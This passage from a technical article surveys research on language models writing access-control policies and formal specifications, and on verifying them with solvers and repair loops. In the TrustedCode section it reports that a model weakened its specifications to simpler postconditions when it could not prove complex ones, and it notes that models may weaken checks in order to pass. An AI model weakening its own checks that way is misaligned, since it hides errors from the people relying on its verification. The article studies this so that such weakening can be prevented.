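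Generated policies can also leave conditions in English. One lets guests operate smart plugs "within designated time slots approved by the homeowner", which matches the description but does not determine whether a guest may switch on a lamp at nine. LACE has a language model make complex decisions like this when the request arrives. The accuracy of those decisions is a better guide to the risk of wrong access than the 100 percent figure. On 1,000 hand-labelled requests, the best model decided 88 percent correctly when it was given the relevant policies, and 86 percent when the system had to find them first. The weakest models got 57 percent right in the second setting.

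### Why the rates differ so much

A low score can also come mostly from missing policies, which grant no access. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked a Claude model to translate 372 single-sentence requirements into Rego, using one plain prompt for each. Only 15.3 percent of the requirements produced a correct policy, meaning one that compiled, met style rules and passed automatically generated tests. But the model returned no code for 295 requirements. Of the 77 policies it did write, 74 percent were correct.

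AutoCedar's evaluation gives two more figures for a model working alone, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. One comes from 200 requirements with gold policies, and the other from requirements documents for a course-registration system, a conference-management system and a medical-records application.

| Study | What the model received | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | English requirement and schema | Passing every check in a generated plan | 33.60% (Astra), 30.67% (Opus 5) |
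| Vatsa and colleagues, gold policies | English requirement and correct schema | Same permit set as the gold policy | 66.0% |
| Vatsa and colleagues, real documents | Requirements document, no schema | Right decision on a request drawn from the document | 34.5% of requests |
| Vatsa, Hall and Eiers | The model's own explanation of a policy | Same permit set as the original | 86.4–93.7% for most reasoning models |
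| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | One sentence, no schema | Compiling, meeting style rules and passing generated tests | 15.3%, or 74.0% where the model returned code |
| Cheng and colleagues | Description of a smart-home rule | Automated checks and human annotation, after corrections | 100% |

Strictness alone does not explain the pattern. Matching a gold policy exactly is at least as hard as passing a plan, yet GPT-6-Luna's score on the gold policies was about twice Astra's on CedarInstruct. Both datasets began with structured rules that a model rewrote in English. A program translated the structured rules directly into Cedar to produce the gold policies, but AutoCedar had to recover CedarInstruct's rules from the English, so anything the rewriting made unclear could affect the answer key as well as the answers. The scenarios also matter, since GPT-5.5 passed 85 of 100 CedarBench plans in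 one attempt, more than twice its success rate on CedarInstruct.

For the real documents, a model also had to invent the vocabulary, or schema, for its policies. GPT-6-Luna's schemas could express 253 of the 316 test requests, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. Most of the errors came from the medical-records application, where the policies decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly. Vatsa and colleagues attribute this to a schema with generic resources and broad actions, which could express many requests but not the distinctions the rules depended on.

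Other inputs give the model more information. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) describes a model that infers rules from logs of past access decisions. In each of ten runs, the rules wrongly allowed at most 0.8 percent of the denied requests that the researchers had held back for testing. A log contains hundreds of example decisions, but they include the old system's mistakes. *Reparo* (2026) covers policies written from the evidence in a code repository and compares them with separately generated tests.

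### Typical errors

The midnight payment came from an exception that overrode a restriction it was never meant to lift. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, and Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, describe other recurring faults, most of which also widen access:

| Fault | What the requirement covers | What the model writes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Records "for their team" | A rule without the team condition | Users reach other teams' records |
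| Person replaced by role | "The assigned nurse" | A rule for anyone with the role of nurse | Every nurse gets access |
| Missing prohibition | An action that certain users must not perform | Denial by default, with no rule that forbids the action | Another rule can still permit it |
| Boundary too wide | Files under `project-data/` | Anything that begins with `project-` | Unrelated project files become readable |
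| Overgeneralised example | Storage for logs and backups | Any storage with "log" or "backup" in its name | A store named "catalog" matches too |

A missing prohibition is easy to overlook because the policy works correctly on its own. For example, a policy that denies everything by default stops nurses from changing prescriptions, but if someone later adds a rule that lets all clinical staff change them, nurses can too. In the experiment with single prompts, the model left out the explicit prohibition in 5 of 8 policies that needed one. It also left out the ownership condition in 3 of 5 policies and a status condition, such as "pending", in 4 of 9. These counts are too small to give reliable rates. Compiling the code would not have exposed any of these faults.

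Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also warn of a fault specific to Rego. If a policy does not set its default to deny, a request that matches no rule gets an undefined result, which a carelessly written application may treat as permission. None of the 77 policies had this fault.

### The specification paradox

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers argue that verified policy writing faces a "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox". A language model is useful when the user describes a policy in ordinary prose, but then there is often no ground truth to verify the model's interpretation against. A complete formal specification would provide that ground truth, but an ordinary program can compile such a specification into a policy, so there is little need for a language model.

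The payment example supports the first half of the argument. Once someone has written its two floors, a program can join them with "or" to get the correct policy, without a model. A model might even do worse. For the synthetic organisation, Zhou and colleagues also included the verification plan in the 9B model's input. Before the model had trained on that organisation's cases, it still failed 41.8 percent of them.

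But an incomplete specification can still be useful. A company could specify only that nobody may issue a payment outside business hours and leave a model to write the rest of the policy. That one rule is enough for a solver to catch a policy that allows a payment at midnight. The guarantee is narrow, since a policy that let every employee issue payments at noon would pass. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers describe their two cases as opposite ends of a spectrum.

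A rule written in English can be ambiguous. Suppose a company's rule is that managers may issue payments "only in business hours and only for approved invoices, unless they are on the corporate network". The exception could lift only the need for approval or both restrictions, and no solver can tell which the company meant. The benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from structured rules or existing policies and producing the English afterwards. A company usually starts with the English and has no correct policy to compare the result against.

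But its finance director could settle the question in a minute. A model could draft the question, then use the answer to rewrite the ambiguous sentence as a condition that a solver can check. So the paradox rules out a guarantee based on prose alone, but not one based on prose and a person's decisions about what it means. Such a guarantee is only as good as those decisions, and it depends on someone noticing the ambiguity.

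## How can a model and a verifier produce a policy together?

Once people have decided what a requirement means, a model can write a policy and a verifier can check it against the specification. The verifier is the program that runs the checks, usually a validator and a solver. If a check fails, the model receives the failure, with a counterexample if there is one, and revises the policy. The verifier then runs every check again, including those that passed before, and the process repeats until the policy meets the specification.

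The payment policy shows why checks that have already passed need to be repeated. As before, M means the person is a finance manager, B means it is business hours, A means the invoice has approval, and N means the request comes from the corporate network.

| Attempt | Policy | Failed check | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (M and B and A) or (M and N) | Ceiling: B | A manager on the corporate network issues a payment at midnight |
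| 2 | M and B and A | Floor: M and B and N | A manager on the corporate network cannot pay an unapproved invoice at noon |
| 3 | M and B and (A or N) | None | None |

In attempt 2, the model deletes the entire network exception to block the midnight payment. This satisfies the ceiling but removes access the company wants to give. A verifier that repeated only the failed check would accept the policy. The model could also respond to the second counterexample by restoring the old exception word for word, which would allow the midnight payment again.

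### Why a model can repeat a mistake

Engineers used this kind of loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, before language models could write code. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes its two phases. A search program first finds a candidate that works for a small set of inputs. A solver then searches all possible inputs for one on which the candidate violates its specification. If the solver finds one, that input joins the set, and the next candidate has to handle every input in the set correctly.

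A failed candidate cannot come back, because it gives the wrong answer for an input that is now in the set. Jha and Seshia (2014) explain in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that the loop is guaranteed to end with a correct program if the number of candidates is finite. If the number is infinite, the loop may never finish.

In the payment example, the four facts have sixteen combinations, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible permit sets. Each counterexample settles the decision for one combination and eliminates half of the remaining permit sets. The next candidate agrees with all earlier counterexamples, so any new counterexample must concern a different combination, and at most sixteen candidates can fail.

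A language model offers no such guarantee. It receives old counterexamples as text in its prompt, but Vatsa and colleagues point out that it can still reintroduce an old failure in its next attempt.

This happens even when the examples are in the prompt. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, asked models to infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of text strings. A program compared each guess with the correct pattern and returned strings on which the two disagreed. Some guesses still failed on strings the model had already received, so the researchers added an inner loop that tests each guess on all the earlier strings and sends any failures back to the model. In a test of 21 patterns with two levels of nested repetition, removing this loop lowered the success rate from 85.7 to 66.7 percent.

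The full method succeeded in 38.1 percent of runs on the hardest patterns, which had four levels of repetition. When the model received randomly chosen examples instead of counterexamples, it succeeded in 3.2 percent. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, reached 85.7 percent with the full method. Better models thus use counterexamples much more effectively, but they still lack the classical guarantee.

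A repair can also break something that used to work. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, analysed 5,968 runs in which older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, wrote cloud infrastructure code and had up to five chances to repair it. A scanner tested each version against a list of security rules. In 13.8 percent of the runs, a check that had passed later failed, though often for only some of the resources it covered. The figure is 3.3 percent if we count only checks that went from passing for every resource to failing for every resource.

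The three checks that most often switched between passing and failing all concerned access permissions. Repairs that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other repairs, and in most cases the model had added, removed or renamed whole blocks of code. Agyekum and Santos suggest locking the parts that already pass, but have not tested this.

Repeating every check keeps these mistakes out of an accepted policy. The model may still never find an acceptable one, so such systems limit the number of attempts.

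### What the model needs to know about a failure

An error message can say that something is wrong without helping the model to fix it. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested this with 50 small text-adventure games. A model had to write a short list of commands that would win the game, and it had four attempts. They compared different kinds of feedback after a failed attempt:

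| Feedback | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 28% | 16% |
| The rejected command and its position | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus commands that would have been valid | 72% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from the valid alternatives. It made almost no difference whether the model received them in prose or as structured data.

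A solver can return a request and the decision that the policy should have made on it, though it usually cannot list the acceptable policies. This feedback seems to help in a similar way. The 9B model that Zhou and colleagues trained gained far more from such details than from a report of failure alone.

Feedback can't help a model correct errors that the verifier doesn't test for. Ray and Goyal also gave the Qwen model 15 programming tasks, each with one visible test and a set of hidden tests. All 15 programs passed the visible test, so the loop ended immediately, even though one program failed a hidden test. The choice of checks therefore matters at least as much as how the verifier reports failures.

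### Generic properties

Some systems check only for faults that would be suspicious in any policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses this approach to write Cedar policies for AI agents. A program derives the schema from the agent's tool definitions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then writes a policy from the agent's instructions and the organisation's policy documents. Cedar's tools check that the policy is valid and look for vacuous or conflicting rules, and the model can retry up to three times. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the policy matches the source documents.

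The checks in Cedar's tools need no specification, so an organisation can apply them to any policy straight away. But the faulty payment policy would pass them, because it is valid, both of its rules can apply, and they don't conflict.

The verifier would also accept a policy that is missing a prohibition. The policy that Mondl and colleagues publish starts with a rule that permits every action, and other rules forbid particular ones. If the model omits a prohibition, the policy permits that action, but the remaining rules are still valid and consistent. Only the model that judges the policy against the documents could detect the omission.

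Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar policy on recorded runs of agents that work with electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier written 88 rules for these agents and programmed 23 of them by hand. In 300 ordinary runs that broke none of those 23 rules, the Cedar policy blocked at least one action in 167. Of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, it blocked 85. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their policy covers more of the 88 rules than the 23 programmed by hand.

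Many of these blocks may be justified, because the rules require an agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before changing anything. But the block rate does not separate justified blocks from mistaken ones, and a policy that refused every change would have blocked all 86 runs. Some of the Cedar rules also came from outside the pipeline, since Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed them from Hong and colleagues' code.

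### Fixed safety invariants

Engineers can also write down properties that every policy in a particular system must have. In *PACE*, Samdaliri and Yao propose this for firewall rules. Their design uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the operating system's core. One program would report suspicious traffic, a language model would propose a rule to block it, and eBPF would enforce the rule if it passed verification.

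The verifier first checks whether the rule is plausible for this system:

d(rule, K) ≤ δ

K is the known context, such as essential services and trusted addresses, d measures how far the rule departs from safe configurations, and δ is the largest departure allowed. The prototype calculates d by counting violations, for instance when a rule blocks a management address. The verifier then checks five invariants:

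- No rule blocks an essential service.
- No two rules conflict.
- Every packet of data gets exactly one decision.
- Chains of rules that depend on one another have a limited length.
- The system has an earlier verified policy that it can restore.

If a rule fails, the model receives the violated invariant and guidance, such as an instruction to resolve two conflicting rules for the same address. In a test of 1,000 rules from ChatGPT-5, 977 passed the plausibility check, and 963 of those passed every other check. The remaining 14 had chains that were too long. These were first attempts, so the test does not measure how well the feedback works. The prototype also has no eBPF enforcement yet.

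The model does not write the fixed invariants, so it cannot weaken them, but they cover only what the engineers thought of. A rule that blocks a harmless outside address instead of the attacker's could pass every check, and so could one that blocks an important service missing from the list. Samdaliri and Yao acknowledge that any error in the invariants undermines the whole guarantee.

They also argue that separately verified policies remain safe when combined, so an update needs no full recheck. Their theorem assumes that the invariants still hold after the combination, which is not always true. For example, two policies that are each consistent on their own conflict when combined if one allows traffic to an address and the other, with the same priority, drops it. New rules therefore still need checking against existing ones.

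### A target for each requirement

AutoCedar builds a separate specification from each requirements document. Vatsa and colleagues call it the target. The three approaches catch different errors:

| What the verifier checks against | Example | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic properties | Mondl and colleagues | Invalid code, rules that never apply, conflicts | Valid rules that grant the wrong access, forgotten prohibitions |
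| Fixed invariants | Samdaliri and Yao | Breaches of the listed invariants | Anything the list leaves out |
| A target for each requirement | Vatsa and colleagues | Access that is too wide or too narrow according to the target | Errors in the target, actions the document never mentions |

Vatsa and colleagues explain the method using the example of the musician who shares her album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track once it is released. The system should deny everything else.

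AutoCedar first splits the document into sentences and labels each one, so that later pieces can refer to their source. The model then proposes the schema in small parts, such as one attribute or one action at a time, and a person or a language model reviews each part. If a later condition needs something the schema lacks, the model proposes the missing part for review.

Next, the model proposes an intent map, which records how the sentences fit together. The map divides requests into scopes. A scope combines a type of principal, an action and a type of resource, such as users downloading tracks. Within a scope, each separate way to qualify for access is a branch, and a restriction applies to every branch:

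allowed = every restriction and (branch 1 or branch 2 or ...)

Downloading has one branch for band members and one for the producer, and the embargo restricts both. Making the map requires deciding how to read ambiguous wording. In the document, the producer "may also" download tracks. This could mean that the producer needn't belong to the band, which creates a second branch, or that a band member must also be the producer, which adds a condition to the existing branch.

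The map also records whether the document lists every way to get access. If the document doesn't make this clear, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.

The model then writes each condition as a short piece of Cedar, called a condition atom. Automatic checks reject atoms that cannot be right, such as vacuous ones. The reviewer compares a plain-English explanation of each remaining atom with its source sentence.

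AutoCedar itself calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved pieces, without using a model:

1. Each branch becomes a floor, which combines the branch's conditions with all the restrictions on its scope.
2. If the list of permitted cases is complete, the ceiling joins the floors with "or".
3. If the list is incomplete, each restriction becomes a ceiling.

For the album, this produces:

| Scope | Floors | Ceiling |
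|---|---|---|
| Users downloading tracks | Band member and not under embargo; producer and not under embargo | (Band member or producer) and not under embargo |
| Users streaming tracks | Fan and released | Fan and released |

The floors and the ceiling of each scope cover the same requests, so only one permit set can pass. This depends on the sentence that denies everything else. If the document lacked that sentence and the reviewer treated both lists as incomplete, the embargo would be the only ceiling on downloads, and streaming would have none. A policy that let every user download every track not under embargo would then pass.

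AutoCedar also checks that each floor contains at least one request. If one sentence let fans stream only unreleased tracks and another restricted all streaming to released ones, the floor would be empty. AutoCedar would then remove conditions one at a time to find the smallest group of contradictory conditions. It can send that group back to the model or stop and report it.

### Writing the policy and repairing it

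AutoCedar finalizes the checks before the model writes any policy, because a model that could not pass a check might otherwise weaken it. The model receives the schema and a plain-English summary of each floor and ceiling. It receives the Cedar text of a floor or ceiling only after a policy has failed that check.

When a policy fails, a program assembles a repair packet for the next attempt. The packet names the failed check, includes any counterexample and gives a direction:

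| Failed check | Problem | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The policy allows a request that it should deny | Tighten |
| Floor | The policy denies a request that it should allow | Loosen |
| Liveness | The policy denies every request in a group where it should allow at least one | Expand |

If the policy is invalid or can raise an error, the model makes a local correction instead. The program also keeps a history of attempts and alerts the model when it is repeating earlier ones. Unlike the classical method, this does not rule out repeated mistakes.

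The album policy passed on its first attempt, so Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule by hand to show a failure. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads a track under embargo, and the packet sent to the model contained an instruction to tighten the policy. In a real run on the requirements for CyberChair, a conference-management system, the first policy was too strict and stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. The model was instructed to loosen it, and the second policy passed all 79 checks.

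A program could have joined the album's floors into a valid policy without any search. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it works for every target AutoCedar calculates. Search is needed when someone else supplies the target, because a liveness check may require access that no floor contains. For ordinary requirements documents, then, AutoCedar is useful mostly for building the target, and the model's final policy mainly restates it.

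### What AutoCedar guarantees

If AutoCedar returns a policy P, Cedar's validator has accepted P and the solver has confirmed every check in the target. For each scope q, this means that

L ⊆ sem(P) ∩ q ⊆ U

L contains every request in q that some floor allows, and U contains every request in q that all the ceilings allow. P therefore allows everything in L and nothing in q outside U. It also passes any liveness checks, and it raises no errors for requests in the scopes.

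By default, the model has 20 attempts to write a policy that passes every check. If none succeeds, AutoCedar returns no policy and reports how many checks still fail.

It also does not guarantee that the target is right. In the album run, the approved condition for the producer required only that the user be a producer, not the producer of that album, so the producer of any album could download it. A language model acting as reviewer approved the condition, and the policy passed every check. Vatsa and colleagues later use this case to show how a reviewer could correct the target by adding each album's producer to the schema.

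### How well the loop works

Vatsa and colleagues tested the search on the 221 tasks of CedarBench. They made 79 of the tasks by changing official Cedar examples and wrote the other 142 by hand, covering cases such as emergency access and delegated permissions. Each task supplies a schema and a verification plan, so AutoCedar only has to find a policy that passes.

AutoCedar solved all 221 tasks with both models tested. GPT-5.5, at its low reasoning setting, needed an average of 1.67 attempts and cost 4 cents per task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 2.51 attempts but cost 2 cents. The same plan guided the repairs and defined success, so this result measures how well AutoCedar finds a policy that satisfies a given plan, not how well it interprets a requirement.

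A further test on 100 of the tasks varied what GPT-5.5 received:

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Average violations left per task | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and schema, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 | $1.42 |
| Schema and verification plan, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 | $1.62 |
| Repeated attempts with the verifier's ordinary output | 94 | 0.10 | $5.73 |
| Repeated attempts with AutoCedar's full feedback | 100 | 0.00 | $5.83 |

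With the plan, the model solved no more tasks in one attempt, but its failed policies came much closer to passing. With repeated attempts and ordinary verifier output, it solved ten more tasks. With AutoCedar's feedback, it also solved the last six, at almost the same cost. Six tasks is a small number, and the test does not separate the effect of the directions to tighten or loosen the policy from the effect of the rest of the feedback.

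Requirements documents are a harder test because AutoCedar has to build both the schema and the target. Vatsa and colleagues derived the 316 requests, with expected decisions, from existing annotations of the rules in the course-registration, CyberChair and medical-records (iTrust) documents. They then translated each request by hand into each generated schema's vocabulary, where the schema could express it. GPT-6-Luna did the writing both in AutoCedar and in direct generation, the table's term for the model working alone.

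| Document | Requests | AutoCedar: expressible | AutoCedar: correct | Direct: expressible | Direct: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 67 | 58 | 58 | 47 | 42 |
| CyberChair | 41 | 31 | 31 | 17 | 16 |
| iTrust | 208 | 181 | 179 | 189 | 51 |
| Total | 316 | 270 | 268 | 253 | 109 |

AutoCedar correctly decided 99 percent of the requests it could express, compared with 43 percent for direct generation. Most of that gap comes from direct generation's coarse schema for iTrust. On the other two documents, direct generation correctly decided 58 of the 64 requests it could express, and its main problem was that it could not express the other 44.

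AutoCedar could not express 46 of the 316 requests, so it handled 85 percent of the full set correctly. Vatsa and colleagues attribute some of these gaps to the documents, which include statements about workflow and are sometimes inconsistent. The two wrong decisions involved relationships that the requirements state only indirectly.

The test's requests came from rules in the documents, so the test, like AutoCedar's target, would be unlikely to reveal a policy that also allows an action no document mentions.

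## What does a proof show when a model also wrote the specification?

A model that misreads a requirement can put the same mistake into both the policy and the specification. In the ambiguous payment rule, for example, the exception for the corporate network is meant to lift only the need for approval. A model might think it also lifts the limit on business hours, and write both the policy and the verification plan that way. As before, M, B, A and N stand for finance manager, business hours, approved invoice and corporate network.

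| Check in the misread plan | Faulty policy | Correct policy |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: M and B and A and not N | Pass | Pass |
| Floor: M and N | Pass | Fail |
| Ceiling: M and (A or N) | Pass | Pass |
| Ceiling: B or N | Pass | Pass |
| Liveness: M and ((B and A) or N) | Pass | Pass |

The ceiling on hours should have been B, but the misreading changed it to "B or N". The faulty policy contains the same misreading, so the solver correctly finds no request that the policy permits outside that ceiling. Because the floors and ceilings meet exactly, the faulty permit set is the only one that can pass.

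This is worse than a plan that omits the limit on hours, because the correct policy would still pass under that plan. Here the correct policy fails because the solver returns a counterexample in which a manager on the corporate network cannot issue a payment at midnight, and a repair loop would prompt the model to loosen the policy until she can.

### What the solver still settles

The solver's verdict is as reliable for a model-written specification as for one written by a person. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that a model may produce nonsense when it writes a proof, but the proof checker rejects anything invalid and makes the model try again. With Cedar, the model doesn't write the proof, because the solver works directly from the policy and the plan. The proof doesn't show whether the plan was the right thing to check.

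In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise one of Anthropic's software toolkits. This produced 16 sets of code changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. They add that it does not yet show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification.

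A failed check therefore deserves more trust than a passed one. A failed check on a policy usually comes with a concrete request, which someone who knows the business can judge regardless of who wrote the specification. A passed check comes with no such request for them to review.

### AutoCedar against gold policies

Vatsa and colleagues measured how often a policy that passes its own plan is still wrong. They built 200 cases from 43 application domains. For each domain, they designed an outline by hand, had a language model add actions and rules, and reviewed the result themselves. They sampled combinations of these rules and filled in values. An ordinary program compiled each combination into a gold policy and a schema, and a language model rewrote the same combination as a requirement in English.

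AutoCedar received the English and the gold schema but never saw the gold policy. It built a plan from the English and searched for a policy that passed. Afterwards a solver compared that policy with the gold one in both directions. The researchers also checked whether the gold permit set G would itself have satisfied the plan:

L ⊆ G ⊆ U

As before, L contains every request that the floors require, and U every request that the ceilings allow.

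| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| AutoCedar did not finish | 3 |
| Policy passed its plan and matched the gold policy | 178 |
| Policy passed, but a floor required access that the gold policy denies | 16 |
| Policy passed, but a ceiling excluded access that the gold policy allows | 2 |
| Policy passed, but the plan had both faults | 1 |

All 197 finished policies passed their own plans, and 178 of them (90.4 percent) were equivalent to the gold policy. A pass is therefore informative, because the same model matched the gold policy in only 66 percent of cases when it wrote policies directly. The search found an equivalent policy whenever the plan allowed the gold policy, so all 19 mismatches came from errors in the plan.

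Less reassuringly, in 17 of the 197 cases (about one in twelve), a floor required access that the gold policy denies. Because the finished policy passed the floor, it must grant that access. The solver has therefore proved that the unwanted grant is present, and it would have rejected any version without it.

The error rate could well be higher in practice. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements are more explicit than real documents, because a model wrote them from complete structured rules. AutoCedar also had the correct schema, which removes another source of mistakes. But people might have caught some of the faulty plans. The researchers have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers, so a language model probably approved them.

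### Weak, vacuous and wrong specifications

The faults in a specification differ in what they do to the correct policy, and this determines how anyone could discover them.

| Fault | Meaning | Payment example | Does the correct policy pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The intended permit set satisfies the specification, but so do others | No ceiling on hours | Yes |
| Vacuous | Every permit set satisfies it | A ceiling of "B or not B" | Yes |
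| Wrong | The intended permit set violates it | A floor of "M and N" | No |

A bad policy passes a weak specification because no check covers the bad grant, a vacuous one because no check could fail, and a wrong one because the policy and the specification share an error. A single plan can be weak in one place and wrong in another. In the misread payment plan, the ceiling on hours is too generous, and the second floor requires the policy to allow midnight payments.

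A company can expose a wrong specification by testing it with a policy the company already trusts. That policy would still pass a specification that is too weak, so finding weakness requires a policy the company knows is bad. Both tests depend on knowledge that doesn't come from the model.

Specifications for ordinary programs have the same faults. They usually consist of a precondition, which states what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. If no input meets the precondition, the specification is vacuous and any program satisfies it. A postcondition that leaves out a case is weak. Researchers have studied these faults more in specifications for programs than in those for access policies, and on larger sets of tasks.

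### Programs that verify against their own specifications

The closest parallel to a self-written policy plan is in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* by Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), who built VeriCodeBench, a set of 400 programming problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. A model receives a requirement in English and the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output). It writes a formal specification, then a program, and a verifier for the programming language checks the program against the specification.

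People had separately written out the obligations that each requirement implies. A program uses a solver to test whether the model's specification covers them, in a direction that depends on the kind of obligation:

- For a postcondition, the model's specification must imply the obligation, so it has to promise at least as much.
- For a precondition, the obligation must imply the model's condition, so the model gets no credit for excusing the program from inputs that it should handle.

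One Python problem requires a function that returns x if a flag is true and y if it is false. Claude Sonnet 5's first specification required only that the result be x when the flag is true. A function that always returned x would satisfy it.

Qian and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 5. With one attempt per problem, 71 percent of the programs verified, but only about 44 percent both verified and had a specification that covered the whole requirement. So roughly 38 percent of the verified programs had a specification that missed at least one obligation. Sonnet 5 did best, with about 60 percent of its attempts succeeding on both counts.

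The gap varies greatly between languages. These totals combine the four models, with 400 attempts per language:

| Language | Programs that verified | Of those, specification covered everything | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 225 | 67 | 30% |
| Java | 326 | 188 | 58% |
| Rust | 287 | 196 | 68% |
| Python | 298 | 252 | 85% |

This isn't a fair comparison of the languages, because the problems differ too. C specifications have to state many details about memory, such as which parts a function may change, any of which could be left out by mistake. Access policies might vary in a similar way, with a plan for three simple roles much easier to complete than one for delegated and temporary permissions.

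Repeated attempts with feedback work well for finding a policy but do little about this problem. Qian and colleagues let the models repair failed programs while keeping each specification fixed, so the repairs could not make an incomplete specification complete. The repairs added 148 programs that verified, but only 46 of these had a complete specification. For DeepSeek on C, the number that verified rose from 34 to 60, while the number that also covered the requirement rose only from 8 to 11.

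They also tried to improve the specifications by having the model list the separate constraints in the requirement, translate the list into formal conditions, and review the result for omissions. Average coverage rose from 71.6 to 77.6 percent, but the share of programs that verified fell from 71.0 to 65.6 percent, apparently because fuller specifications are harder to satisfy. Complete successes therefore rose by less than two points. Adding repairs brought them to 49.1 percent.

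Judging systems by how many of their outputs pass therefore tends to favor those that write weaker specifications. Kimi's results on Rust show how misleading the pass rate can be. It had 91 verified programs out of 100 with its own specifications, and also 91 with specifications written by people, but only 57 of the first 91 met the whole requirement. In two cases, its program passed its own specification but failed the human one because a multiplication might produce a number too large to store, and its own specification had not required the multiplication to be safe.

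The coverage test can err in both directions. It matches conditions conservatively and limits how many it combines, so it may score some adequate specifications too low. Qian and colleagues also note that a specification with full coverage can still be too restrictive. The 38 percent figure is an estimate, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few matching errors.

### Why other studies find fewer weak specifications

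Models look much worse at writing specifications in a different test, but that test found almost no weak specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, the newest from late 2025, on 164 small programming problems. The models wrote specifications for Rocq, a system for machine-checked proofs.

The researchers tested each specification on outputs known to be right or wrong instead of comparing it with a reference. One problem asks for a list with every third element, starting with the first, sorted and the rest unchanged. For the input 5, 1, 2, 3, the right output is 3, 1, 2, 5. A good specification must accept this and reject 0, 1, 2, 0, where every third element is in order but zeros have replaced the 3 and 5. A specification that didn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input would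 accept both.

Each problem had about 756 correct results on average, along with 10 incorrect ones from deliberately altered programs. A language model tried to prove that the specification accepted every correct result. If it judged that the specification also accepted an incorrect one, it tried to prove that too, and a successful proof meant the specification was too weak.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28 percent of the problems. But when the same model tried to prove the correct results for specifications written by human experts, it succeeded for only 30 percent of them. Most of the failures are therefore weak evidence of bad specifications, since the model usually failed with good ones too. The clearest fault was in the syntax, with 22 percent of Gemini's specifications failing to compile and a far higher share for the older models.

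Across the six models, 107 specifications passed on every correct result, and none was found to accept an incorrect one. This seems to contradict VeriCodeBench, but Yang and colleagues gave the models a correct program along with the description, so a model could use the program to settle any case the description left unclear. Someone writing a new access policy has no correct policy to consult. The problems were also simple, and the specifications that passed hundreds of proofs were probably simpler still.

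A study of VeriFast, a verifier that tracks how C programs use memory, shows the effect of starting from English more directly. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave three older models 303 functions, each in three versions. The first version described the function's behaviour in English, the second stated it as a formal contract (a precondition and a postcondition), and the third added details needed for the proof. At least two of the researchers compared each contract the models produced with the original.

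| What the model received | Equivalent | Stronger | Weaker | Otherwise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Formal contract | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Formal contract with further details | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |

Each row of the table covers 909 outputs. The models weakened one contract in eight when they wrote it from English, and almost never when they already had a formal one. Only 31.4 percent of all outputs verified, mainly because of the models' limited knowledge of VeriFast. The table's counts include outputs that failed verification, so they measure how faithfully the models translated the contracts, not how many weakened contracts passed.

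The people doing the comparison also initially disagreed on more than 275 of the outputs based on English, which Fan and colleagues attribute to ambiguous descriptions. If two experts cannot agree on whether a contract matches a comment, the comment has no single clear meaning for a model to capture.

A model that can edit its specification during the search may weaken it to finish. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python programs into a verification language, write formal specifications for them, and correct both for up to ten rounds. When the model could not prove complex postconditions, it fell back on the simplest ones. Ten programs are only anecdotal evidence, but the risk is easy to remove by finalizing the specification before the search begins, as VeriCodeBench and AutoCedar do.

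### Checking for vacuity

The easiest remedy is to have the solver test each floor and ceiling for vacuity before using the plan. The test doesn't require knowing the intent, and it catches the ceiling "B or not B".

A vacuity check finds no problem in the misread payment plan, because the plan's conditions are meaningful even though they are wrong. The floor, "M and N", requires some requests to be allowed but not others, and the ceiling, "B or N", excludes payments made at night from outside the network. All 19 faulty plans in the gold experiment also passed AutoCedar's vacuity checks.

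### Changing the policy on purpose

Mutation testing can find weaknesses in a plan that a vacuity check would miss. A program makes small changes to a policy that has passed, such as deleting a condition, and runs the plan on each altered version, or mutant. If a mutant passes, the plan does not detect that change.

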